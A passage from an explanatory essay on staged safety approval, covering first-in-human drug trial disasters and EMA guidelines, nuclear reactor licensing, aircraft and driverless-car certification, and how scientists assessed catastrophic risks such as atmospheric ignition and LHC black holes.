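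Testing the results repeatedly during a trial makes a false positive more likely. If a board tests for a difference at the usual 5 percent threshold five times, a useless drug has about a 14 percent chance of seeming to work at least once. Protocols therefore fix the number of tests in advance and require stronger evidence at the early ones. Boards generally accept weaker evidence for stopping a trial because of harm, since wrongly abandoning a drug is usually less bad than continuing to injure people with it.

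A first trial has too few people for this kind of statistics, so its stopping rules are mostly simple counts. The European Medicines Agency wants the protocol to state these rules clearly for a single volunteer, a group, the next dose and the whole trial, and to say whether each one stops dosing permanently or only until someone has reviewed the data. The protocol should also limit how much of the drug may reach the bloodstream. Investigators must compare that limit with the highest level in any one volunteer, because an average could hide a person whose body clears the drug slowly. They may not repeat a dose that has already triggered a rule against going higher.

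Under the guideline, the protocol also names the members of the group that must review the data and agree before the trial moves on, and it states how each member is related to the company. The group must put its conclusions in writing before the next step. The agency asks companies only to consider including independent experts, so company staff and the doctors running the trial may still make the decision themselves. Regulators can also intervene, for example through the FDA's clinical hold, but they will usually hear about a bad reaction after the investigators do.

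### TGN1412: when animals mislead

On 13 March 2006, eight healthy men took part in the first human trial of TGN1412, an antibody that stimulates T cells, a type of immune cell. The research company Parexel ran the trial for the drug's developer, TeGenero, in a unit on the grounds of Northwick Park Hospital in London. Six men received the drug and two received a placebo. The six each received 0.1 mg/kg, in infusions that started ten minutes apart, according to *Cytokine Storm in a Phase 1 Trial* (Suntharalingam, Perry and colleagues, 2006), a report by the hospital doctors who later treated them.

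After about an hour, the men developed severe headaches, back pain and shivering. Their immune systems were releasing large amounts of cytokines, the molecules that drive inflammation. Within 16 hours all six were critically ill, with damaged lungs, failing kidneys and abnormal blood clotting. All survived, but two needed intensive organ support for 8 and 16 days. *Living in LALA land*, a later review of antibody engineering, reports that some of the men had permanent injuries.

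The dose was very low by the usual standards. According to PharmaTimes' *Final ESG report recommends new safeguards for first-in-man trials*, monkeys had received 500 times as much, or 50 mg/kg, without apparent harm. For very large proteins injected into the blood, the FDA recommends scaling by weight instead of surface area. Its calculation would have divided 50 mg/kg by a safety factor of 10, allowing a first dose of 5 mg/kg, fifty times what the men received. Even a safety factor of 100 would have allowed five times their dose.

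A safety factor helps when people react to a drug as animals do, only more strongly, but it helps little if the animals hardly react at all. *Beyond Body Weight*, a review of methods for predicting human doses, attributes the failure to a difference in where the drug's target, a molecule called CD28, appears on the T cells of people and monkeys. *Living in LALA land* adds that researchers seem to have underestimated the role of another region of the antibody, which also has to engage other receptors before the T cells activate. Giving the monkeys higher doses would not have shown the investigators what the drug would do to people.

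The UK medicines regulator, the MHRA, found no evidence of contamination or manufacturing problems and concluded that Parexel had followed the protocol, according to BioCentury's *MHRA issues report on TeGenero trial*. A government-appointed expert group led by Gordon Duff concluded that the antibody had set off the cytokine storm by acting on its intended target, as Science|Business' *New approaches needed to make sure Phase I trials are safe* reported. The FDA had warned in 2005 that some drugs, including monoclonal antibodies, can do harm through an exaggerated version of their intended effect, and that the active dose may then be a better guide than the no-observed-adverse-effect level (NOAEL).

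The fault lay in the protocol. The Royal Statistical Society's *Report of the Working Party on Statistical Issues in First-in-Man studies* (2007) found that TeGenero and its advisers had foreseen a cytokine storm and judged the risk to be low. Neither the MHRA's medical assessor nor the ethics committee questioned the interval between volunteers. The first infusion began at 8 a.m. and the sixth at 9 a.m. Since the headaches took 50 to 90 minutes to start, the investigators had dosed nearly everyone before the first man's symptoms could have warned them. They had also promised to monitor cytokines closely, but under the protocol the blood samples went to an outside laboratory eight hours after the infusions, too late to help.

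Waiting a few hours after dosing the first man would probably have spared the other five. This precaution is more dependable than a better starting dose because it requires no new science and no knowledge of why monkeys differ from people. The Duff group recommended both for similar trials. Pharmafile's *Tighter safeguards proposed for high-risk clinical trials* reported that the group wanted only one person to receive the first dose, with enough time for a reaction to develop. The group favoured the MABEL for calculating that dose, but the MABEL is only as reliable as the experiments behind it, and TeGenero's tests on human blood cells had also failed to reveal the danger. Scientists reproduced the reaction only after the trial, when they fixed the antibody to a plastic surface before adding the cells. They found that the men had received close to the dose with the greatest effect.

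### BIA 10-2474: when a safe dose becomes a harmful one

Ten years later, the trial in Rennes, France, went wrong at a later stage. The drug, BIA 10-2474, blocks FAAH, an enzyme that breaks down one of the body's own cannabis-like chemicals. The Portuguese company Bial hoped it would treat pain and anxiety, among other conditions. Mallet, Dubray and Dualé (2016), in *FAAH inhibitors in the limelight, but regrettably*, describe how the research company Biotrial first gave volunteers single doses, rising to 100 milligrams, and then tested how food affected the drug. Nobody had a serious reaction. In January 2016, Biotrial was giving repeated daily doses and had reached 50 milligrams a day when six volunteers suffered serious adverse events after five or six doses. One died and the other five went to hospital, according to *Elevated Brain Fatty Acid Amide Hydrolase Induces Depressive-Like Phenotypes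 in Rodent Models*.

Each daily dose was half of what earlier volunteers had safely taken as a single dose. But by the fifth day the men had taken 250 milligrams in total, and the single-dose stage could not show what effect that would have.

The first man fell ill on the evening after his fifth dose and went to hospital. The next morning, the staff gave the other volunteers their sixth. French government inspectors later criticised Biotrial for not checking on his condition before continuing, and for not telling the others, who might have refused the dose. A stopping rule is useful when the cause of an illness is still unclear. A single sick volunteer may have caught something or had an unrelated stroke, so staff may understandably carry on. But if they must first be confident that the drug is to blame, several more people may take it in the meantime.

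The escalation had arguably gone on too long already. An expert committee of the French medicines agency concluded that much smaller doses were enough to block the enzyme almost completely, so the higher doses exposed volunteers to more of the drug with little prospect of learning how to treat anyone. There had also been more warning signs in the animal studies than in the TGN1412 case. According to *Enhancing anandamide signalling through fatty acid amide hydrolase inhibition*, some animals died as researchers raised the dose to find the maximum the animals could tolerate, and others were weak and unsteady even at doses below the toxic range. The significance of those signs is easier to see now than it would have been in 2015, because animals given enough of almost any drug will become ill.

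At first nobody knew whether the danger came from BIA 10-2474 itself or from blocking FAAH. The FDA put trials of other FAAH inhibitors on hold, including the one described in *The effects of inhibition of fatty acid amide hydrolase (FAAH) by JNJ-42165279*, which was paused from January to December 2016. After nearly 18 months of investigation, US and European regulators concluded that BIA 10-2474 had caused harm by acting on something other than its intended target, as *Targeting the Endocannabinoid System in the Treatment of Posttraumatic Stress Disorder* reports. Hundreds of people have taken other FAAH inhibitors without similar harm. TGN1412, by contrast, injured people by acting on its intended target, so knowing what a drug is meant to do is not enough to predict how it will harm people.

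### What Europe changed

In March 2007, a year after the London trial, the European Medicines Agency published a draft, *Guideline on Requirements for First-in-Man Clinical Trials*, whose full title limited it to drugs that might be "high-risk". The final version, issued later that year, dropped "high-risk" from the title and covered strategies to identify and reduce risks in first trials generally. According to *Beyond Body Weight*, the London disaster led to MABEL-based doses for high-risk biological drugs, more tests on human tissue, and sentinel dosing.

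Trials then changed in a way the 2007 guideline had not covered. Companies used to run a study of single doses, analyse it, and apply to run another with repeated doses. Increasingly, they combined both in one protocol, along with tests of the effects of food and other drugs. This saves months, but it can leave investigators only a few days between parts to decide whether the results justify continuing. BIA 10-2474 was tested in a trial of this kind.

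The European Medicines Agency's *Strategies to identify and mitigate risks for first-in-human and early clinical trials* was revised in 2017, and the revision took effect in February 2018 and is still the version on the agency's page. It applies to all new chemical and biological drugs, and several of its additions would have mattered in Rennes. A company must set the maximum exposure for each part of the trial in advance, taking into account the point at which the drug has fully blocked its target and a higher dose should bring no further benefit. Before repeated dosing begins, the single-dose part should normally have covered the blood levels the company expects repeated doses to produce. The investigators must review everything known about earlier groups, including reactions that appeared after the decision to raise the dose. In *Revised guideline on first-in-human clinical trials* (2017),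 the agency also highlighted the new advice on stopping and on reviewing data as it comes in.

The guideline makes it harder to relax these limits during a trial, when there is pressure to continue. Investigators need approval for a substantial amendment to the protocol if they want to exceed the maximum exposure or spend less time than planned reviewing the data before raising the dose. They can spend longer on the review without such an amendment if the protocol allows it.

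Most of the other precautions depend on how uncertain the drug's effects are, and the agency has the company assess that uncertainty first. For example, a company can propose dosing several volunteers at once if it gives a clear scientific reason why the risk is low. Regulators and ethics committees can reject a bad reason, but only if they recognize that it is bad. In 2006, TeGenero told the ethics committee that the risk of a cytokine storm was low, and the committee let it dose eight men in one morning.

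## How are reactors, aircraft and driverless cars tested before they are certified?

Investigators can begin a drug trial with one volunteer and a small dose. A company developing a new kind of nuclear reactor usually has to build the whole plant before it can run a similarly limited test, and an accident could harm neighbours who never agreed to take part. Aircraft makers and driverless-car companies face both problems to a lesser degree.

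### A permit to build, then a licence to operate

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) traditionally licenses a reactor in two steps. Under the U.S. Code's *Construction permits and operating licenses* (2020), a company must first get a construction permit. After finishing the plant, it updates its application and asks for a licence to operate.

The NRC can grant a construction permit while questions about the plant's safety are still open. Under section 50.35 of its regulations, which FindLaw reproduces, the applicant must describe any safety features that still need research and plan research "reasonably designed to resolve any safety questions" about them. The NRC must then have reasonable assurance that the research will settle those questions by the latest date for finishing construction, and that the plant can run at that site without undue risk. The NRC's newer rules for commercial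 plants, Part 53, keep the separate construction permit (*Construction permits*, Code of Federal Regulations) and repeat the test for open questions (*10 C.F.R. § 53.1333*).

The NRC is more lenient than the FDA in one respect. It can accept a good plan for finding missing safety information later, whereas the FDA can stop a first trial because the application has too little information to assess the risks. This is reasonable because a plant with no fuel in it cannot expose anyone to radiation, so the company is mostly risking its own money until it asks to load fuel.

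Developers of new designs still use this route. In December 2023, for example, the NRC gave Kairos Power a construction permit for Hermes, a small test reactor in Tennessee that uses molten salt as coolant. Kairos needs a separate licence to run it.

### The Fermi 1 case

The two-step method nearly ended in its first contested case. In January 1956, the Power Reactor Development Company applied to build a reactor, later called Fermi 1, on the shore of Lake Erie, about 35 miles from the centre of Detroit. Its fairly new design used fast-moving neutrons and would produce more nuclear fuel than it consumed.

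According to the U.S. Supreme Court's *Power Reactor Co. v. Electricians* (1961), the report on the plant by the Atomic Energy Commission's advisory committee on reactor safety was "at best noncommittal". The Commission, the NRC's predecessor, still granted a provisional construction permit that August without a public hearing, as the law then allowed.

Three labour unions challenged the permit, but the Commission upheld it in 1959 after long hearings. It found reasonable assurance, "for the purposes of this provisional construction permit", that a reactor of this general type could run at the site without undue risk, but said it would want a higher degree of assurance before letting the reactor operate.

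In June 1960, a divided panel of the federal appeals court in Washington set the permit aside, holding that the Commission had to make the same definitive finding of safety before construction as before operation. The judges also held that the Commission needed "compelling reasons" to allow a reactor near a large city and had found none.

The Supreme Court reversed this ruling by seven votes to two. The statute clearly required a finding of adequate protection before the reactor operated, but it did not specify what the Commission had to find before construction. The Commission's own regulation did, and it distinguished an earlier finding, which concerned only the "general type" of reactor and allowed for missing information, from a later one on the final design. The Court thought the Commission had good reason to separate them, because reactor technology was changing quickly and engineers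 might solve a problem while building the plant. The Commission had also followed this procedure for all nine provisional permits it had granted for developmental power reactors, and the congressional committee that oversaw it had never suggested a change. The Court found no requirement for "compelling reasons" in the law.

The unions worried that the Commission would struggle to refuse a licence to a plant after a company had spent a fortune building it. The Court answered that the company was building "at its own risk" and might lose its whole investment. The government and the company had both conceded that the Commission could not take the investment into account. The unions could oppose the operating licence at a hearing and then in court. Even with a licence, the company would have to raise the reactor to full power in steps, with a public hearing at each step.

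Justice William Douglas, joined by Hugo Black, dissented. He noted that the Commission itself had said nobody had "positively established" that such a reactor could run without a credible possibility of releasing significant amounts of fission products, the radioactive remains of split atoms. Douglas thought the law required the Commission to settle this before construction. Once the company had invested millions, he wrote, "the momentum is on the side of the applicant", and no agency would want to be responsible for a "white elephant".

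The Commission licensed the reactor to operate in 1963. On October 5, 1966, a loose piece of zirconium blocked the flow of coolant to part of the core, and some of the fuel melted. The accident did no known harm outside the plant. In another dissent, in the U.S. Supreme Court case *Morningside Renewal Council, Inc. v. United States Atomic Energy Commission* (1974), Douglas noted that the reactor had not operated regularly since the accident and that its decommissioning had begun.

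The accident supports Douglas up to a point, because the Commission had approved a plant that then partly melted. But the loose metal came from a liner that the designers had added late, as an extra safety measure, so a stricter review of the 1956 plans would not have examined it. The gradual increase in power, which the Court had relied on as a safeguard, probably did limit the damage, since the reactor was running well below full power when the fuel melted.

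### From first fuel to full power

Reactor operators raise power in steps, much as investigators raise a dose in a drug trial. After loading the fuel, they bring the core to criticality at almost no power. Criticality is the point at which the chain reaction sustains itself. This "zero-power" test checks the computer models of the core, its geometry and the performance of the control rods while generating little heat, according to New Atlas' *Modular next-gen US nuclear reactor goes critical* (2026). The operators then increase the power, and at each step they compare temperatures, coolant flow and radiation with the predicted values before going further.

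The low-power steps are safer because fission products build up as a reactor runs. An accident might release these materials, and they keep producing heat after the chain reaction stops. A core that has hardly run therefore has less to release and needs less cooling.

For the same reason, the early tests show little about accidents at full power. A zero-power test cannot show whether the cooling system works, because the reactor produces almost no heat. If the zirconium at Fermi 1 had come loose during such a test, it would probably have done no damage, and the operators might not have noticed it.

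### A faster route for test reactors

The US Department of Energy is now trying a quicker method. In May 2025, President Donald Trump ordered it to get at least three advanced reactors to criticality by July 4, 2026. The department normally authorizes only a small number of experimental reactors on government land, but it chose 11 projects in August 2025, according to Rigzone's *Antares Successfully Tests Nuclear Microreactor*. The Department of Energy (2026) reported that four reactors met the deadline. The last, built by Aalo Atomics, went critical on July 4, eight months after the company broke ground.

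The pilot programme keeps most of the physical steps. POWER's *Valar Atomic's Ward 250 Becomes Second Reactor to Go Critical* (2026) reports that the developer Valar Atomics won approval for its preliminary safety analysis in February 2026 and its final one in April, then underwent a review of its readiness to operate. Its Utah reactor went critical on June 18 and then began to increase its power.

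The programme bypasses the NRC at this stage and avoids much public scrutiny. The department rewrote its safety rules and shared them with the companies before the public knew the new rules existed. NPR's *Secretly rewritten nuclear safety rules are made public* (2026) found that the department had cut about two-thirds of the pages. Christopher Hanson, a former chair of the NRC, said in *The Trump administration has secretly rewritten nuclear safety rules* (2026) that rewriting the rules in secret was a poor way to win public trust. The department replied that it was removing unnecessary regulation without jeopardizing safety.

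Some of the new wording is plainly weaker, although shortening a rulebook does not necessarily weaken it. Under the old rules the environment "must" be protected, but under the new ones consideration "may be given" to avoiding harm, according to NPR's *The Trump Administration exempts new nuclear reactors from environmental review* (2026). The article also reported that the department had excluded advanced reactors from reviews that had typically required a public assessment of what an accident could do. Adam Stein of the Breakthrough Institute, an environmental think tank, thought the exclusion was appropriate for some of the reactors. Edwin Lyman of the Union of Concerned Scientists thought designs that had existed mainly on paper needed more rigorous review.

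The programme is less dangerous because its reactors are small. Valar's has an initial test power of 100 kilowatts, whereas the core of a large commercial reactor produces about three million kilowatts of heat, so a bad accident at Valar's site could release far less radioactive material. But the department has overstated the results. Rigzone reported that after the first reactor went critical, the department said the test "confirms that the reactor can operate safely". A zero-power test cannot confirm that. Valar was more accurate in saying that criticality "proves the physics" and that "power operations prove the engineering".

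Developers still need an NRC licence to use these designs commercially. *NRC Finalizes Rule to Streamline Licensing* (October 2026) reported that they may now support their applications with test data from the pilot. They must identify any differences in design, site or hazards between the test reactor and the commercial one that could affect safety. Ho Nieh, who chairs the NRC, had earlier promised not to make developers "start over from scratch", according to the American Nuclear Society's *NRC proposed rule for licensing reactors authorized by DOE, DOD*. Reusing evidence from an earlier stage is a large part of the purpose of staged approval, as long as the NRC judges the evidence for itself rather than simply adopting the department's conclusions. Twelve NRC staff members have been working alongside the pilot projects. That should help the agency understand the data, though officials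 who have spent months helping a project may find it harder to reject its application.

The NRC has also proposed a quick licensing route for very small reactors that could do only limited harm, according to the National Law Review's *NRC Proposes New Licensing Framework for Microreactors* (2026). To qualify, a developer would have to show that an accident would expose a person at the site boundary to no more than 1 rem of radiation, roughly three years of natural background exposure in the United States. The reactor could contain no more than 10 metric tons of uranium, plutonium and thorium.

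### Aircraft: test flights and type certificates

An aircraft maker needs flight-test results to get its design approved, but it generally cannot fly an aircraft without an airworthiness certificate. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) therefore issues experimental certificates, which allow a particular aircraft to fly for a stated purpose, such as research or showing that the design complies with the rules.

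An experimental aircraft may not carry passengers or cargo for pay. It must stay inside an area the FAA assigns until tests have shown that the pilot can control it throughout its normal range of speeds and manoeuvres, and that it has no hazardous characteristics. Test flights normally take place over open water or thinly populated land. The FAA generally allows only essential crew on early flights, and the pilot must tell anyone who flies that the aircraft is experimental. Keeping test flights away from populated areas limits how many people on the ground a crash could harm, roughly as a small trial limits how many patients a new treatment could harm.

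The crew starts with gentle flying and gradually extends the range of speeds, altitudes and loads, which engineers call expanding the envelope. One danger is flutter, in which air flowing over a wing feeds a vibration until the wing breaks. At each speed, the crew shakes the wing and engineers measure how quickly the vibration dies away. If the vibration lasts longer at higher speeds, they can estimate the speed at which it would not die away at all, and stop well short of it.

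This is a better progression rule than those in most drug trials because engineers get a warning while the wing is still intact, whereas investigators often learn that a dose is too high when it makes somebody ill. But the method depends on the warning being gradual. On some designs the vibration changes abruptly with speed, so test crews increase speed in smaller steps as they approach the predicted limit.

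The FAA's final approval is a type certificate, which covers the design rather than an individual aircraft. Early in the process, the FAA and the maker settle the "certification basis", the list of requirements the design must meet. Most of these come from the rules in force when the maker applied, and the FAA writes "special conditions" for novel features that the rules do not adequately cover. The FAA and the maker then agree how the maker will show that the design meets each requirement, for example by calculation, ground test or flight test.

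When the list is settled early, the maker knows what it has to build, and the FAA has a written standard to point to if the maker later asks for leniency. However, the list may miss hazards that its writers did not foresee.

*Certified Safe*, which bases its scheme for AI models on type certification, supports the method by citing the safety record of American airlines: only two deaths since 2010, despite more than ten million flights a year. The paper appeared before a collision near Washington, D.C. killed 67 people in January 2025. That collision was not a failure of type certification, and the earlier record is only partly due to it, because airline safety also depends on pilots, mechanics and air traffic controllers.

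### Driverless cars: three permits in California

The United States does not require federal approval for driverless cars as it does for aircraft, so states do much of the regulating. California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) issues separate permits for testing with a safety driver, testing without one, and deployment, meaning use by the public. A robotaxi company also needs permission from the state's Public Utilities Commission, and this year's DMV rules do not change that, according to Covington's *California's New AV Rules Open Door to Heavy-Duty Deployment* (2026).

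Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, had passed all three DMV stages by 2023, and that August the Public Utilities Commission let it charge for rides in San Francisco at any hour. On October 2, a human driver hit a woman there and threw her into the path of a Cruise car. The car braked but ran over her. It then started to pull over with her underneath and dragged her about 20 feet.

The DMV suspended Cruise's permits for driverless testing and deployment on October 24. It said the cars were not safe for public operation and that Cruise had misrepresented information about their safety. The DMV said Cruise had at first shown officials video that ended before the car dragged the woman, but Cruise said it had shown them the whole video. The company could still test with safety drivers, so the DMV in effect sent it back to the first stage. General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business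 in December 2024.

The accident shows a weakness in judging cars mainly by the miles they have driven. Cruise's cars had covered millions of miles without a driver, but they had rarely, if ever, had to detect a person trapped underneath. The dispute over the video also shows how much the DMV depended on Cruise for evidence about its own cars.

California rewrote its driverless-car rules in April 2026, as described in the California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026). A company must complete 50,000 miles of testing in each phase before it moves on, or 500,000 miles for heavy trucks, which the state had previously barred. It must also prepare a safety case, a structured argument that its hardware, software and operations are safe. Companies have to report more about collisions, system failures, hard braking and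 stranded vehicles. The DMV can limit a company's fleet size, or the places, speeds and weather in which it drives, without suspending its permit. Police can now cite a company when its car breaks a traffic law. Sidley's *California Finalizes a New Regulatory Regime for Testing and Deploying Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) adds that anyone who drives a car remotely needs a dedicated permit, while remote assistants need only an ordinary driver's licence.

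The mileage requirement is weak evidence by itself. By the rule of three, a car that has no crashes in 50,000 miles could still have a true crash rate as high as one in about 17,000 miles, or roughly one every 15 months for an average American driver. The United States has a little over one road death per 100 million miles, so a company would need more than 200 million miles without a death to show, with 95 percent confidence, that its cars are no deadlier than average. Most of the evidence for letting a car go driverless therefore has to come from the safety case and from the less serious failures that the DMV now requires companies to report.

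### How the three compare

| | Reactors | Aircraft | Driverless cars in California |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entry standard | Reasonable assurance about the general design before construction, and a full safety finding before operation | Structural checks and ground tests before flights for certification | A permit to test with a safety driver |
| Exposure limit | No fuel during construction, then low power | Essential crew only, away from crowded areas | A safety driver at first, plus any DMV limits on fleet, place, speed or weather |
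| Progression rule | Measurements match predictions at each power level | The aircraft is controllable and vibrations die away at each speed | Required miles, then a safety case that satisfies the DMV |
| Who bears the risk | Investors during construction, then workers and neighbours | Test crews, and to a lesser extent people on the ground | Other road users from the first mile |

The volunteers in a drug trial bear most of the risk and have agreed to it. Test pilots are in a similar position, and they know more about the danger than most volunteers do. People who live near a reactor have not agreed to the risk, though under the traditional process they can object at a hearing.

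Pedestrians are the least protected by distance. Driverless cars have to learn to cope with other people, so a company cannot do all its testing on empty roads. It relies on a safety driver instead, which is a poor substitute when the car drives well enough for the driver to stop paying attention. In 2018, an Uber test car killed a woman in Arizona while its safety driver was looking at a phone.

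All three exposure limits also depend on the harm from a failed test staying roughly where the test happened, which is not true of a trial that uses a live virus.

### When the money has already been spent

Douglas's worry about momentum applies wherever a company has to invest heavily before the final decision, even if nobody is corrupt or irrational. Suppose a reactor costs $5 billion to build and will then produce electricity worth $6 billion more than it costs to run. Society loses a net benefit of $1 billion if the regulator refuses permission before construction, but $6 billion if it refuses afterwards, because the construction money has already been spent. A regulator who weighed these benefits against the danger would therefore accept six times as much expected harm from the plant once it was built as before construction.

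A finished plant is worth more than a drawing, so this differs from the usual sunk-cost fallacy, in which people spend more on a bad project because they have already spent a lot. The law dealt with this in 1961 by excluding the investment from the decision. But phrases like "reasonable assurance" leave room for judgement, and the investment could influence officials without their admitting it or even noticing.

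It is hard to tell how often this happens. In his 1974 dissent, Douglas cited a law review article that called the conversion of construction permits into operating licences for nuclear power plants "automatic". This could be because regulators could not bring themselves to refuse, or because companies fixed whatever the regulators complained about during construction.

Cruise is a partial counterexample, since the DMV suspended its permits even though General Motors had spent billions of dollars on it. But a pedestrian had been badly injured, and the DMV believed Cruise had misled it. A regulator that only has doubts about a finished reactor is in a weaker position. The DMV could also return Cruise to an earlier stage, whereas a power reactor that is not allowed to run is of little use.

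Money already spent can also discourage regulators from demanding changes. New Hampshire complained to the U.S. Court of Appeals for the First Circuit (1969) that the Atomic Energy Commission was not making a company plan for the hot water its plant would discharge. The state wanted the planning done before the Commission issued a construction permit, "instead of waiting until heavy investment has been made". The judges had "the utmost sympathy" with this but concluded that the Commission lacked the authority to require it.

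One remedy is to make more of the decision before construction. The NRC's *Early Site Permits; Standard Design Certifications; and Combined Licenses* (1989) introduced a single licence to build and operate a plant, as an alternative to the two-step process. Under the single licence, the NRC settles most safety questions at the start and specifies the checks that the finished plant must pass, much as the FAA does with a certification basis. This approach is close to what the appeals court wanted in 1960. It suits designs that engineers already understand, but is harder to use for new ones because some of the evidence must come from the first plant.

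For a new design, it helps to keep the early stages cheap, because a company that builds a small test reactor first has less to lose if the results are bad, and so does the agency that has to tell it to stop. A rule change that the NRC proposed in July 2026 could make the early stages more expensive. It would let developers start building parts of a plant that are not significant for safety before they have a construction permit, according to the American Nuclear Society's *A closer look at the NRC's reactor licensing revamp*. Those parts pose little radiation risk, but the developer would have spent more money by the time the NRC made its first safety finding.

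The pressure can come from a deadline as well as from money. The Department of Energy's pilot reactors were small and relatively quick to build, but the president had set a public deadline for them. An official with doubts about a reactor in June 2026 would have had to risk missing the deadline to act on those doubts.

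## What is done when a test could not be contained or undone?

Staged approval requires early failures to be survivable, but in some experiments the smallest test that would reveal the harm could also cause all of it. If a nuclear explosion could set fire to the atmosphere, the first one hot enough to show this would do so by starting the fire. A cooler explosion would be safe, but it would provide little evidence about hotter ones.

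Scientists facing such experiments have tried to calculate the risk, contain the experiment, or redesign the product so that they could stop it. In at least one case, they have called for nobody to run the experiment.

### Calculating the risk instead of testing it

During the Second World War, the physicist Edward Teller worried that a fission bomb might start runaway fusion in the air. Scientific American's *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth* recounts how he raised the problem with colleagues on the US bomb project, including Hans Bethe, who headed its theoretical division. They concluded that the bomb would not start such a reaction, and the project tested its first bomb in July 1945.

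Teller, Emil Konopinski and Cloyd Marvin set out the calculations in report LA-602, which Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon* dates to 1946, the year after the test. They compared the energy that fusing nitrogen nuclei would add to a patch of hot air with the energy that its electrons would radiate away. If the air always loses more energy than it gains, the reaction dies out.

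Where the three physicists did not know a number, they assumed a dangerous value. Nobody had measured how readily nitrogen nuclei react with one another, for example, so they assumed that two nuclei reacted every time they met. The energy losses still exceeded the gains, although the ratio fell to about 1.6 at a little over a hundred billion degrees. No bomb then under consideration could heat enough air to that temperature. Even so, they allowed for a "distant probability" that the air could burn in some less simple way, and they asked for further work because the argument was complex and had little experimental support.

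Physicists had better evidence about the risks of the Large Hadron Collider (LHC), the proton collider at CERN, the European laboratory near Geneva. Critics feared it might create a tiny black hole that would swallow the Earth, or a "strangelet", a hypothetical lump of matter that could convert ordinary matter into more of itself. Before the collider started, CERN asked five physicists, four of them from its own theory division, to review the danger.

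*Review of the Safety of LHC Collisions* (Ellis, Giudice and colleagues, 2008) argued that similar collisions had already happened in nature. Cosmic rays are fast particles from space, and some hit the atmosphere with more energy than a collision in the LHC. More than 3 × 10²² of these have struck the Earth since it formed. The collider's two main detectors expected about 2 × 10¹⁷ collisions between them, so the Earth has survived the equivalent of more than 100,000 LHC programmes.

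The comparison is not exact, because anything a cosmic ray creates keeps moving at great speed and might pass through the Earth, whereas the product of two beams meeting head-on could be slow enough to stay. The review therefore also considered white dwarfs and neutron stars, which are dense enough to stop a fast black hole with no electric charge. If cosmic rays made dangerous black holes, those stars would have disappeared long ago, but astronomers can still see them. Ellis and colleagues concluded that there was no basis for any concern.

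*Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) objects that physicists kept the same conclusion but changed their reasons for it as new theory undermined the old ones. It adds that in 2010 John Ellis, one of the reviewers, called the safety reviews a "foregone conclusion". Physicists should replace an argument when they find a flaw in it, but experts who were confident in the flawed argument could be making the same mistake with its replacement.

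### The chance that the calculation is wrong

Suppose a safety report puts the chance of a catastrophe at one in a billion. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out that this is only the chance if the report's argument is sound. The overall chance is:

P(harm) = P(harm | sound) × P(sound) + P(harm | flawed) × P(flawed)

Suppose that one argument in a thousand of this apparent quality has a serious flaw, and that if this one does, the chance of catastrophe is also one in a thousand. Then:

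P(harm) = 10⁻⁹ × 0.999 + 10⁻³ × 10⁻³ ≈ 10⁻⁶

The total is one in a million, a thousand times the report's figure, and nearly all of it comes from the second term. If the physicists lowered their estimate from one in a billion to one in a trillion, the total would still be about one in a million.

A flaw rate of one in a thousand is not especially pessimistic. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between one in a thousand and one in a hundred biomedical papers if all received as much scrutiny as those in the top journals. They also describe the Castle Bravo hydrogen bomb test of 1954. Physicists at Los Alamos, the laboratory that had built the first atomic bombs, predicted a yield of 4 to 8 megatons, but their model neglected the contribution of one form of lithium. The bomb released 15 megatons, and the fallout killed a Japanese fisherman.

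Colliders have had a flawed safety argument too. An analysis for an earlier American machine, the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider, put the risk from strangelets below two in a billion per year. The analysis had about 30 steps, so a one in 10,000 chance of a mistake at each step would give a 0.3 percent chance of at least one mistake. The collider had been running for five years when Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom noticed that the argument from the Earth's survival ignored a selection effect. People will always find that their own planet has survived, however rarely planets do. Tegmark and Bostrom corrected for this and put the risk below one in a trillion per year, so the original conclusion still held even though the argument for it was incomplete.

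The hardest number to estimate is the chance of harm if the argument is flawed. A reader who discovers a flaw has roughly the same evidence as before reading the report, so this number should depend on how plausible the disaster seemed then. If a reader put the chance that a collider would destroy the Earth at one in a billion before seeing any safety review, the formula gives a total of about one in a billion, and the possibility of a flaw makes almost no difference.

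The formula therefore does not show that the LHC was too dangerous to run. Ord and colleagues wanted someone to justify an estimate of the missing number, the chance of disaster if the safety argument was flawed. If society would accept at most 1,000 expected deaths from the machine, and the argument had a one in 10,000 chance of being flawed, that number would have to be below 0.15 percent. Many physicists would presumably put it far lower, but the safety report gave no reasons for doing so.

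When a risk is estimated at one in a billion, extra uncertainty mainly means that the true risk could be higher, because the estimate has almost no room to fall. If the estimate were near 50 percent, the true risk could just as easily be lower.

Any safety argument may be flawed, but several independent arguments are less likely to all fail. If two arguments each have a one in a thousand chance of failing, and the failures are unrelated, the chance that both fail is one in a million. The analysis of black holes at the LHC combines arguments in a somewhat similar way. The first is that the black holes would evaporate. The second is that, if they did not, they would probably keep an electric charge, so those made by cosmic rays would have stopped inside the Earth without harming it. The third is that, even if both claims were wrong, the survival of dense stars would rule out the dangerous kinds.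 These arguments are not fully independent, because people with the same training and employer may miss the same things. Ord and colleagues recommend a second team whose job is to show that the experiment is dangerous.

Calculation is most trustworthy when the theory is well tested, similar natural events are on record, and someone with no stake in the project has checked for mistakes. Biologists who make a new organism usually have much less evidence to rely on.

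### Containing the experiment: Asilomar

In July 1974, a committee of the US National Academy of Sciences called for a pause in some research on recombinant DNA, which scientists make by joining genetic material from different organisms and usually grow in bacteria. Nobody knew whether a common gut bacterium carrying genes from a tumour virus, for example, could escape and make people ill.

Scientists from several countries met at Asilomar in California in February 1975 to decide whether to end the pause. They agreed that most of the work could resume if researchers matched their precautions to the estimated risk. *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, 1975) described four levels of containment.

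| Level | Type of experiment | Main precautions |
|---|---|---|
| Minimal | Scientists can assess the hazards accurately and expect them to be minimal | Lab coats, prompt disinfection, no eating or smoking |
| Low | Creates new kinds of organism that should not be much more harmful or behave differently in the wild | Restricted access, and safety cabinets for work that produces aerosols |
| Moderate | Could well create something able to cause disease or disrupt an ecosystem | Gloves, air pressure that keeps microbes in, and weakened host organisms |
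| High | The disease or disruption could be severe | Air locks, showers on leaving, treated air and waste, and rigorously tested weakened hosts |

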